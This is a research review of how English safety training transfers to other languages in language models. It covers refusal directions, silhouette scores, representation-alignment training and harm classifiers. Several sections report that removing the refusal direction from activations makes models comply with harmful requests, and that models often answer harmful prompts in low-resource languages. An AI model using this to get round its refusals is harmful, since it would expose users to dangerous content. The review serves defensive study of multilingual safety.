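Scaling laws describe how pretraining loss falls as models and datasets grow. Multilingual versions add the help that one language gives another. The largest study is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They keep the usual formula for loss but replace the amount of data with an effective amount:

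$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}$$

Here *D_t* is the text in the target language, and each *D_i* is the text in one of three other languages that often appear alongside it in training. *D_other* is everything else. The weights τ convert a token of another language into its worth in the target. Suppose a model trains on 1 billion tokens of Swahili and 100 billion of English, and an English token is worth 0.05 of a Swahili one. The effective amount is then 6 billion tokens. Doubling the Swahili text raises it to 7 billion, and removing all the Swahili lowers it to 5 billion. (The weight is invented.)

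Rare languages often run out of new text, so developers repeat what they have. Once a model has seen all *U* unique tokens of a language, the formula counts further repeats for less and less:

$$S(D) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

*D* is the number of tokens including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repeats lose value. If λ were 1, four passes through the text would count as 1.95 passes, and no number of passes would count as more than 2. The first repeated token counts as much as a new one, so the curve has no jump or kink where the repeats begin.

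The researchers chose a smooth formula, so it could not have produced a threshold even if the data contained one. How well the formula fits is better evidence on whether there is one. It explained 98% of the variation in loss among experiments held out at random, and 82% among new mixtures of languages. The 82% fell to 66% without separate weights for the three most common companion languages. A large threshold in one of the main languages would probably have spoiled the fit, but a small one in a rare language might not.

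To measure more directly how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on an even mixture of two, and counted how many tokens the two-language models needed to reach the same loss. When one language helped another, as Spanish helped Portuguese, the advantage appeared early in training and then stayed about the same. Languages with the same script helped each other more on average. Similarity to English may also predict how well safety transfers.

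*ATLAS* does not give the weights τ, but a second formula in it has published coefficients. It predicts the loss in each language when a model trains on equal amounts of *K* languages:

$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. The positive exponent means that adding languages leaves less of the model's capacity for each one. The negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because training on the others helps.

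Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages. Covering 40 languages equally well with the least compute would take 1.4 billion parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 274 billion tokens, or about 6.9 billion per language, 32% less than before. This reduction grows gradually as languages are added, and there is no particular number of languages at which sharing begins.

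We can infer little about rare languages from this. The experiments behind the formula used mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, and only the mixture of 50 included Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. The formula also assumes equal amounts of text in each language, whereas real pretraining data contains far more English than Swahili.

### Where the smooth curves stop

The newer *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption. The researchers trained models on varying mixtures of ten languages and measured how much each language lowered the loss in every other. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Japanese's contribution to Chinese, for example, is the average amount that adding Japanese to different combinations of training languages lowers the loss in Chinese. Calculating this for seven languages requires training 127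 models, so the researchers also used an existing method that estimates the values from a single run.

In their formula, the usual loss for language *j* is multiplied by a factor that depends on the mixture:

$$L_j = \left(E_j + \frac{A_j}{N^{\alpha_j}} + \frac{B_j}{D^{\beta_j}}\right)\left(\sum_i p_i\,\phi_{ij}\right)^{-\gamma_j}$$

The new law uses *p_i*, the share of language *i* in the training text, and φ, how much language *i* contributes to language *j*, scaled so that the most helpful language gets 1. An earlier law counted only languages from the same family. When Cao and colleagues held Chinese at 5% of the text and swapped Spanish for Japanese, the earlier law predicted no change in the Chinese loss and explained none of the variation, while the new law explained 93%. Japanese is not related to Chinese, but the two share many written characters.

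The fitted curves were again smooth and predicted the loss of models larger than those used to fit them. Lower loss also came with higher accuracy on three tests of language understanding. Even so, some abilities may not improve smoothly. Du and colleagues found that performance on exam questions stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to a certain level.

The researchers trained 50 models with 243 million parameters on random mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. Before fitting the curves, they removed every mixture in which a language had 1.5 billion tokens or less, because training became unstable there. This exclusion is the most important detail for a threshold. The instability could be ordinary noise or a real breakdown at low amounts of data, and smooth curves fitted to the remaining models cannot show which.

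Many languages fall in that range. For example, the web collection used for *ATLAS* contains 770 million unique tokens of Swahili. Cao and colleagues did include smaller amounts in some hand-picked mixtures, one of which was 0.1% Malay, or about 100 million tokens. But there were far fewer of these mixtures, and the amounts were too widely spaced to locate an abrupt change.

### Testing refusal at successive checkpoints

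These studies looked at loss, grammar, translation and a board game, but not refusal. The BLOOM experiment is closest to what a safety researcher needs, because it fine-tuned each checkpoint in English and tested it in other languages. Replacing the grammar examples with a fixed set of English refusals would make it a study of safety transfer.

The 200 checkpoints from *Copy First, Translate Later* are public and close enough together to test whether refusal training begins to transfer when languages come to share representations. Researchers could train each checkpoint on the same 500 English refusals and some helpful answers to harmless requests, then test it in the other eight languages. They would have to compare each result with the same checkpoint's refusal rate in English, since an early checkpoint may learn refusal poorly in every language. If refusal in Chinese caught up with English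 soon after the middle layers began to support translation, shared representations would be a likely cause. If it caught up much later, the obstacle would more likely be how the model turns those representations into an answer.

However, the run could not show how much Chinese text is needed. All eight languages had the same share of the data, so each checkpoint trained on more Chinese had also been trained on more English and for longer overall. Separating these effects would take several pretraining runs with different shares of Chinese.

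## How similar to English must a language's representations be?

If English safety training reaches other languages through shared representations, it should work best in the languages that a model represents most like English. Researchers have tested this on finished models, mostly by comparing similarity with safety across a few languages. Safety tends to be better where similarity is higher, but researchers have not yet found a level, on any measure of similarity, at which transfer suddenly starts.

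### Matching sentences to their translations

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to make several models less toxic, training them on 24,576 English prompts that each had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

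Toxicity fell less in some languages than in others. To see why, Li and colleagues took 200 prompts with their translations and recorded mGPT's activations for each. For a prompt in Korean, for example, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar activations was its translation. Across languages, the correlation between the share of correct matches and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.78 in Llama 2 7B, and 0.59 and 0.66 in two sizes of BLOOM.

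The languages on the mGPT plot form clusters rather than a clear line or curve. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest matching accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls. Like the earlier correlations, this one doesn't show whether the reduction in toxicity grows steadily with accuracy or jumps at a threshold. If languages were spread evenly along the accuracy scale, and toxicity fell by 90% in every language in the upper half and 50% in every language in the lower half, the correlation would be about 0.87, higher than any that Li and colleagues measured.

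Matching accuracy may also be a proxy for other factors, because the four languages with the smallest falls had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and most of the languages in the top cluster are close relatives of English. The study included no low-resource languages because the automatic toxicity scorer didn't support them. A predictor of transfer can also work for one model and fail for another, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with languages' shares of Common Crawl.

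Li and colleagues found a plausible mechanism for this transfer. They identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that promote toxic words, often in several languages at once. English DPO reduced the activity of these neurons across the 17 languages. When they suppressed the neurons directly, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Each neuron responds very little until its input matches a pattern well enough, then more strongly as the match improves. Transfer through a single neuron could therefore have a kink, but many neurons with different thresholds would add up to a smoother curve.

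### One refusal direction for many languages

In a study of refusal in 14 languages, Wang and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a single harmfulness direction controls refusal in every "safety-aligned" language, meaning one in which the model already refuses reliably. The directions they computed from different languages were roughly parallel. Removing the English direction from a model's activations made the model comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction instead had nearly the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases.

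The English refusal direction had some influence in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language tested, but less than in most other languages. Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, and removing the direction raised this to 87%. Strengthening the direction cut compliance to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. The claim of universality covers only languages in which a model already refuses, so it can't show how similar to English a language must be for refusal to transfer.

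Parallel directions don't guarantee refusal, because the harmful and harmless prompts may still lie close together. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be the average distance to other prompts of the same kind and *b* the average distance to prompts of the other kind. The prompt's score is:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the prompt lies far from the other group, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. A language's silhouette score is the average over all its prompts. The table gives this score, followed in brackets by the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse.

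| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.31 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.29 (1.4%) |
| Thai | 0.24 (10.0%) | 0.21 (21.0%) | 0.28 (4.5%) |
| Chinese | 0.23 (11.9%) | 0.20 (14.9%) | 0.28 (3.1%) |
| Yoruba | 0.32 (82.9%) | 0.29 (74.0%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

A minimum silhouette score for safety would have to separate Yoruba from the other languages. This is possible only in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest score but by far the worst refusal rate.

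The formula suggests one reason. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the score is 0.33. Halving every distance makes *a* 1 and *b* 1.5, which leaves the score at 0.33 but could push many harmful prompts below the cutoff for refusal. Wang and colleagues do describe Yoruba's harmful prompts as tightly clustered but poorly separated from the harmless ones.

### Graded or binary?

Ivanova repeated the study on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In this model, the silhouette score tracked refusal much more closely:

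| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Ivanova also tested how directions from four of the languages, all except Yoruba, affected refusal in each of the four. A ceiling effect complicates the results. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik only from 92.0% to 99.1%, but it could not have risen by more than 8 points. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest increase that was possible:

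$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *c* is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with. For the English direction in Tajik, Δ is about 0.89, so the intervention removed most of the remaining refusal. The English and Belarusian directions had Δ values of at least 0.56 in every language, except for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, where Δ was 0.13. The Bashkir and Tajik directions either had almost no effect on refusal in those two languages or increased it.

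Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary", but goes too far in also concluding that directions from the two least safe languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. Removing the direction from Tajik, one of the two, raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which gives a Δ of 0.63. Ivanova counts a smaller Δ, 0.56 for the Belarusian direction in Tajik, as successful transfer. The Tajik direction evidently has something in common with the Belarusian one, even though it has little effect in Tajik.

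The correction is also unstable when little refusal remains. A change of one percentage point in compliance moves Δ by about 0.01 in English but by 0.125 in Tajik. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, the confidence interval for compliance (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the original 87.9%, so there may have been no effect.

Five languages are too few to show whether refusal changes gradually or at a threshold. Under the same cutoff assumption as before, the refusal rates imply a mean score 1.65 standard deviations above the cutoff in English, 0.68 above it in Belarusian and 0.29 below it in Yoruba. The mean drops by about 0.97 standard deviations at each step while the silhouette score roughly halves, which is consistent with a steady relationship.

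However, the mean score falls by another full standard deviation from Yoruba to the average of Tajik and Bashkir, while the silhouette score falls by only about a third. The relationship may get steeper at the bottom, or these two languages may be unusual. The study also has no language between Belarusian and Yoruba, where the refusal rate drops from 75% to 39%, so it could have missed a jump there. Ivanova's confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they show how precisely the study measured each language, not whether another language with the same silhouette score would behave the same way.

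The low silhouette scores for Bashkir and Tajik might also partly reflect the choice of layer. Ivanova computed the scores at layer 30, which gave the reference direction for English, but the Bashkir direction most resembles the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less similarity to English in four African languages. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and calculated how much of the English harmfulness direction each language retained:

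$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

Each *r* is a language's harmfulness direction, not scaled to length 1. In the earlier graph-paper example, it is (6, 8) in English and (4, 5) in Swahili. The retained share is (6 × 4 + 8 × 5) / (6² + 8²), or 64%. Unlike the silhouette score, this measure falls if the Swahili arrow gets shorter without changing direction.

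Oppong and colleagues report that, for literal translations of the harmful prompts, 11 of 12 combinations of language and model retained less than 10% of the English direction. The share was negative in six of those 11. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged Llama's refusals to be comparatively better in Swahili. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to fit local culture, the retained shares changed by only a few percentage points.

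The gap between 9% and 27% could mean that languages either join the English representation or stay outside it, as the artificial languages did in the Othello experiments, but only one combination lies above the gap. All 12 values also come from layer 16, so a signal that peaks at another layer would look weaker than it is. The models break Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the activations for Amharic before any safety-related processing. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

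### Making representations more similar

Comparing languages can't establish that similarity causes transfer, because the languages a model represents most like English also tend to have more text. Changing the representations is a more direct test. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this during safety fine-tuning in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. They translated each training prompt into nine other languages and added a training objective that rewards the model for representing all ten versions alike. They gave the model no safe answers in the nine languages.

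For each prompt, they scale the ten activation vectors to length 1 and place them side by side in a matrix. They then calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread along different perpendicular directions. If the vectors all point the same way, only the first singular value is above zero. The added loss for one prompt is:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

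Here *s* denotes the singular values, *s*₁ is the largest, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between them. With two languages, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles). If τ is 1, raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.30.

The table shows the unsafe-answer rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, after ordinary DPO, and after DPO with the added objective.

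| Language | Before | DPO | DPO with similarity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | 46.7% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Urdu | 66.1% | 49.4% | 7.2% |
| Pashto | 78.9% | 70.0% | 8.9% |
| Kurdish | 87.8% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| Swahili | 93.9% | 92.8% | 7.2% |

This is the strongest evidence that similar representations help safety training transfer. English DPO alone barely changed the Swahili rate, but it worked when the model also learned to represent Swahili prompts like English ones. The extra Swahili prompts may have helped in other ways, such as by improving the model's understanding of Swahili.

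Bu and colleagues also tested five languages that were not in the training data, using a different set of harmful prompts. The average unsafe-answer rate fell from 3.6% with ordinary DPO to 0.5% with the similarity objective. In Javanese, the only low-resource language of the five, it fell from 4.1% to 0.3%. The benefit extended to new languages, but their rates were already low with ordinary DPO, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an untrained language with a failure rate as high as Kurdish's.

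The experiment doesn't show how much similarity is enough, because it compares models with and without the objective rather than models at several levels of similarity. Researchers could find out by varying the weight of the objective and plotting refusal against the resulting similarity. They should also measure over-refusal, which the main results omit, because a model that represents all Kurdish prompts like harmful English ones would get a perfect safety score.

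*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to representations of harmful prompts that lie too close to those of harmless ones. It reports that the shortfall in separation compared with English correlates strongly with the rate of unsafe answers. Its training method calculates this shortfall for each example and uses it as a signal for improving the target language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reduced unsafe answers in low-resource languages close to zero, and often to zero. These gains are for languages whose shortfall guided the training, so they are not evidence of transfer to an untrained language. Other researchers dispute whether models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in rare languages.

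### A middle layer organised by meaning

How similar two languages look also depends on which layer of the model one measures. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculated two silhouette scores at every layer, one for how well prompts cluster by language and one for how well they cluster with their translations. In the early and late layers, an English request for a scam message lies closer to other English prompts than to the same request in Swahili, but in the middle layers it lies closer to the Swahili version.

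The researchers chose the layer where the grouping of representations by meaning most exceeds their grouping by language, which they call the semantic bottleneck. In the seven models they examined, this layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations at that layer, using only English, Chinese and Korean prompts. When the classifier detects a harmful request, the system adds an instruction to refuse in the user's language, and the model learns to use this instruction when it answers.

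The table below shows the rate of unsafe answers to translated prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, in the seven languages absent from the safety fine-tuning. KTO is a preference-training method similar to DPO. LASA adds the signal from the middle layer to KTO, so the difference between the two columns is the signal's effect.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: original | KTO | LASA | Qwen2.5-7B: original | KTO | LASA |
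|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 16% | 1% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Vietnamese | 10% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Arabic | 21% | 3% | 1% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Thai | 27% | 2% | 0% | 17% | 5% | 4% |
| Javanese | 12% | 3% | 2% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Bengali | 65% | 15% | 17% | 52% | 28% | 16% |
| Swahili | 58% | 25% | 16% | 86% | 73% | 25% |

Ordinary training transferred well to most of these languages. LASA's middle-layer signal made the most difference for Swahili in Qwen, where KTO left the model unsafe on 73% of prompts. In Llama, LASA did slightly worse than KTO in Bengali. Although LASA finds the layer with the most shared meaning, it still left the models much less safe in Swahili and Bengali than in the other languages.

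The choice of layer mattered. Training the classifier on Llama's last layer gave an average unsafe-answer rate of 8.0% over two tests, worse than KTO alone (4.4%). Bu and colleagues instead got the best safety when they applied their similarity objective to the deepest layers. The two findings may be compatible, because LASA uses a layer where languages already share meaning, whereas Bu and colleagues train the model to create that similarity, and the last layers influence its answer most directly. However, applying their method to the final layer lowered Qwen's scores on a multilingual knowledge test, and the middle-to-late layers gave a better balance between safety and test scores.

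Yang and colleagues also come closest to a dose-response curve for representation quality. They compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on two measures in Swahili: accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the classifier's accuracy at recognising harmful requests. The results fit this formula:

$$A_{\text{safety}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,A_{\text{MMLU}}}\right)$$

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted to the data. The curve rises fastest at low levels of general competence and then flattens, with no jump and no flat stretch at the bottom. Any loss of competence therefore reduces the ability to recognise harm, and the same loss reduces it more when competence is already low. The curve explained 98.8% of the variation.

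The formula has three adjustable constants and the study used only six sizes of Qwen2.5, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it may seem. Yang and colleagues don't report fitting a step or an S-shaped curve for comparison. The curve also describes how well a classifier recognises harm, not how often the model refuses.

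## Do models miss the harm in rarer languages, or see it and fail to refuse?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and still not refused. The response can look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the model has no usable representation of harm in Swahili, it was probably pretrained on too little Swahili, and it needs more text or training that builds a better representation. If the representation exists but doesn't trigger refusal, a little more training may be enough to correct the model, perhaps with only a handful of Swahili examples.

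The evidence suggests that both happen. Even in rare languages, models usually carry a signal that separates blatantly harmful requests from everyday ones, but it often seems too crude to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording.

### A signal that survives in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues make the case that the representation exists. As a formula, their harmfulness direction for a language ℓ, scaled to length 1, is:

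$$v_\ell = \frac{\mu_{\ell,H} - \mu_{\ell,N}}{\lVert \mu_{\ell,H} - \mu_{\ell,N} \rVert}$$

The two μ terms are the model's average activations at the last token of harmful (*H*) and harmless (*N*) prompts. The researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored prompts in all 23 languages along it. They used no Khmer or Yoruba prompts to compute this direction, so it can separate harmful from harmless prompts in those languages only if the model represents them partly as it does prompts in English or Chinese.

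The scores come from the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most in the high-resource languages. Removing it almost ended refusals in Qwen2.5-7B and cut them to under 15% in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the scores measure something that affects refusal in all three models, at least in those languages.

The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even for the worst combinations of model and language. Several combinations had a high AUC but a low refusal rate, which is possible because AUC can stay high while all the scores fall. In all three models, harmful prompts had a lower average score in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them fell in the range where the models refuse.

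To test whether the weaker signal was the cause, Aziz and colleagues added the direction back to the activations, multiplied by a strength between 0 and 3. Refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but peaked at a greater strength than in high-resource languages. Ivanova partly restored refusals in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using the English direction. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

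Recovery shows that the model can still refuse in that language, but not that it had noticed the harm, because a strong enough push along this direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Evidence that the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones has to come from the AUC, or from a push that affects the two kinds of prompt differently.

### Resetting the cutoff with a few examples

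If scores in a rare language have only shifted downwards, lowering the cutoff should restore most of the lost refusals. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier to do this. It describes each prompt by its position along ten perpendicular axes that span the directions of the ten high-resource languages. Logistic regression combines the ten positions into one score, and the researchers choose the cutoff that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. They can also add a few labelled prompts in the target language to the training data.

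While the model writes its answer, the system adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier has labelled the prompt harmful and removes it otherwise. The model's weights don't change. The researchers set the size of the adjustment using the high-resource languages, so they don't have to tune it for each target language.

In a simpler version with a single direction, one or two examples of each kind in the target language often improved classification. Keeping the high-resource direction and resetting its cutoff usually worked better than computing a new direction from so few target-language examples. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing where the cutoff should be, rather than what harm looks like.

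The researchers measured success by refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. The table shows its average over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier with no target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
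| Classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

With no examples from the target language, the classifier still produced most of the gain in Qwen and Gemma, but it made Llama worse. Two earlier methods of steering activations, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. Both are weak baselines, since CAST did no better than leaving the models alone and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of the harmless prompts. The more important comparison is with the unmodified models, where the average rose from 34.0 to 54.5.

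The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the push had not produced a refusal. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, yet 52% of all harmful Amharic prompts were flagged and still not refused. A missing signal or a misplaced cutoff cannot fully explain these failures. Qwen may be unable to write a recognisable refusal in Amharic.

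### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the high AUCs depend on using everyday Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts. They repeated the test with hard negatives from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection created to study over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person.

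Balani and Panda trained a logistic-regression classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and tested it on translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, it had to separate harmful requests from Alpaca instructions. In the hard condition, it had to separate the two halves of XSTest. These are the AUCs:

| Language | Resource tier | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
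|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
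| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, switching to hard negatives lowered the AUC by an average of 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. The average drops for Aya were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

An AUC of 0.79 may sound respectable, but it would make a poor basis for refusal. Suppose the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then:

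$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a share of a normal distribution back into a number of standard deviations. With hard negatives in Qwen, *d* is 3.9 in English, 1.1 in Swahili and 0.2 in Amharic. A cutoff that catches 90% of the harmful prompts would also flag fewer than 1% of the harmless ones in English, but 56% in Swahili and 86% in Amharic.

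### Does the reply hold up?

Balani and Panda describe their 200 "harmful" prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but in XSTest that description fits the 250 safe prompts, and the 200 contrast prompts are unsafe. This is probably a wording error, because XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so the 450 prompts they used must include the unsafe ones. Even if they had swapped the two labels throughout, the AUCs would be the same.

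A more serious problem is that the harmful prompts also change between the two conditions. The easy condition uses blatantly harmful requests from AdvBench, while the hard condition uses XSTest's contrasts, which are short questions. Part of the fall in AUC may come from harmful prompts that are harder to recognise. Using the same harmful prompts in both conditions would show how much of the fall comes from the harmless ones.

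Translation errors are another possible cause. Many XSTest prompts depend on double meanings and figures of speech, and a small translation model may render "kill time" word for word. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and measuring how closely the spelling matched the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same (68 to 69 out of 100), yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is evidence against general translation quality as the explanation. But the check could miss the errors that matter most here, because a word-for-word rendering of "kill time" would translate back into perfect English even if it made no sense in Telugu or sounded violent.

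The effect of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is harder to rule out. Qwen's tokenizer uses about one token per English word for Mandarin and eight for Telugu, and such fragmentation could weaken the signal at the last token. When Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality, resource tier still predicted the fall in AUC, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models. When they also controlled for tokens per word, the correlation dropped to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, neither distinguishable from chance with only nine languages. Fragmentation can't be the only cause, though, because Hindi and Amharic take about the same number of tokens per word in Qwen, yet AUC fell by only 0.069 for Hindi, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

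The researchers also compressed the models to 4 bits per weight to fit them on one small graphics chip, and didn't test the uncompressed versions. Compression clearly left the easy distinction intact, but it might have blurred the finer one, perhaps more in languages the models knew poorly.

Balani and Panda also applied the classifier to different layers in the two conditions, each time choosing the layer that worked best in English. For hard negatives in Qwen, this was layer 23 of 28, well past the middle layers where Yang and colleagues found that prompts group by meaning rather than by language. An English classifier might have transferred better from an earlier layer. But in Aya, the best layer was 20 of 32, close to the middle, and the AUC fell by similar amounts.

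Despite these weaknesses, the results support the main criticism. The losses are large and occur in two different models, and no single weakness readily explains all of them. But the losses concern only three low-resource languages. Cohere's list of 23 languages for Aya Expanse also excludes those three and includes the other six. The gap in that model may therefore reflect which languages Cohere chose to support as much as how much text exists in each.

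Hard negatives also don't explain why models answer blatant requests. In the easy condition, the AUC for Qwen was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. But in tests by Aziz and colleagues, the uncompressed version of the same model refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts in Swahili and almost none in Amharic. The activations held enough information to distinguish most of those harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model didn't use it to refuse.

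It is unclear whether this information represents harm or just the topics and wording that tend to go with it. With 32 examples of each kind, the corrected models refused 12.7% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, but those prompts were all everyday instructions. If the classifier relies on topics and wording, the corrected models would refuse a much larger share of harmless questions about medicines, crime novels or pest control.

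### Closely matched prompts in other studies

A classifier trained in English can fail in Swahili even if the model represents harm in both languages, because the directions may differ. *Minionese* avoids this by training a separate classifier in each of 18 languages. Its prompts come in pairs that differ only in the harmful phrase. For example, one prompt has "inciting violence or harm" where the other has "encouraging peace and support". The classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 in all 13 languages of the top three resource tiers, including Swahili. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of harmful Swahili prompts, and Aya Expanse 8B 95%.

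In Swahili, the models seem to encode the difference without acting on it. However, a classifier trained on Swahili could succeed just by learning which activations go with the word for violence, so its success doesn't show that the models recognize a request as harmful. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the late layers of all three models. Those layers seem to have retained little information even about the difference between violence and peace, unless machine translation had already obscured it.

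Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied a model with much better coverage of its target languages. Sarvam-30B is an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. They compared 100 harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a middle layer, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts in each Indian language had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the English one. The separation was larger in English, at 37 units compared with 22 to 25. Measured along the English direction, the separation in the Indian languages was therefore 53% to 60% as large as in English.

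Kompella and Mahajan also pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction at every step of the answer. This turned 65% of the harmful answers in the Indian languages into refusals, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random push of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful prompts. The difference in effect between harmful and harmless prompts is stronger evidence that the model had detected the harm than a recovery in refusals alone would be.

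Sarvam-30B seems to go wrong after it has recognised the harm. The model sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", smaller networks inside it. In the middle of the model, the experts most closely linked to harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages, but by the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. The model may therefore recognise harm with parts that the languages share but produce refusals with parts that differ by language. If so, English refusal training could leave the parts that produce Hindi or Tamil refusals largely unchanged, however much Hindi or Tamil text the model had read. The study can't show what happens in languages with very little text.

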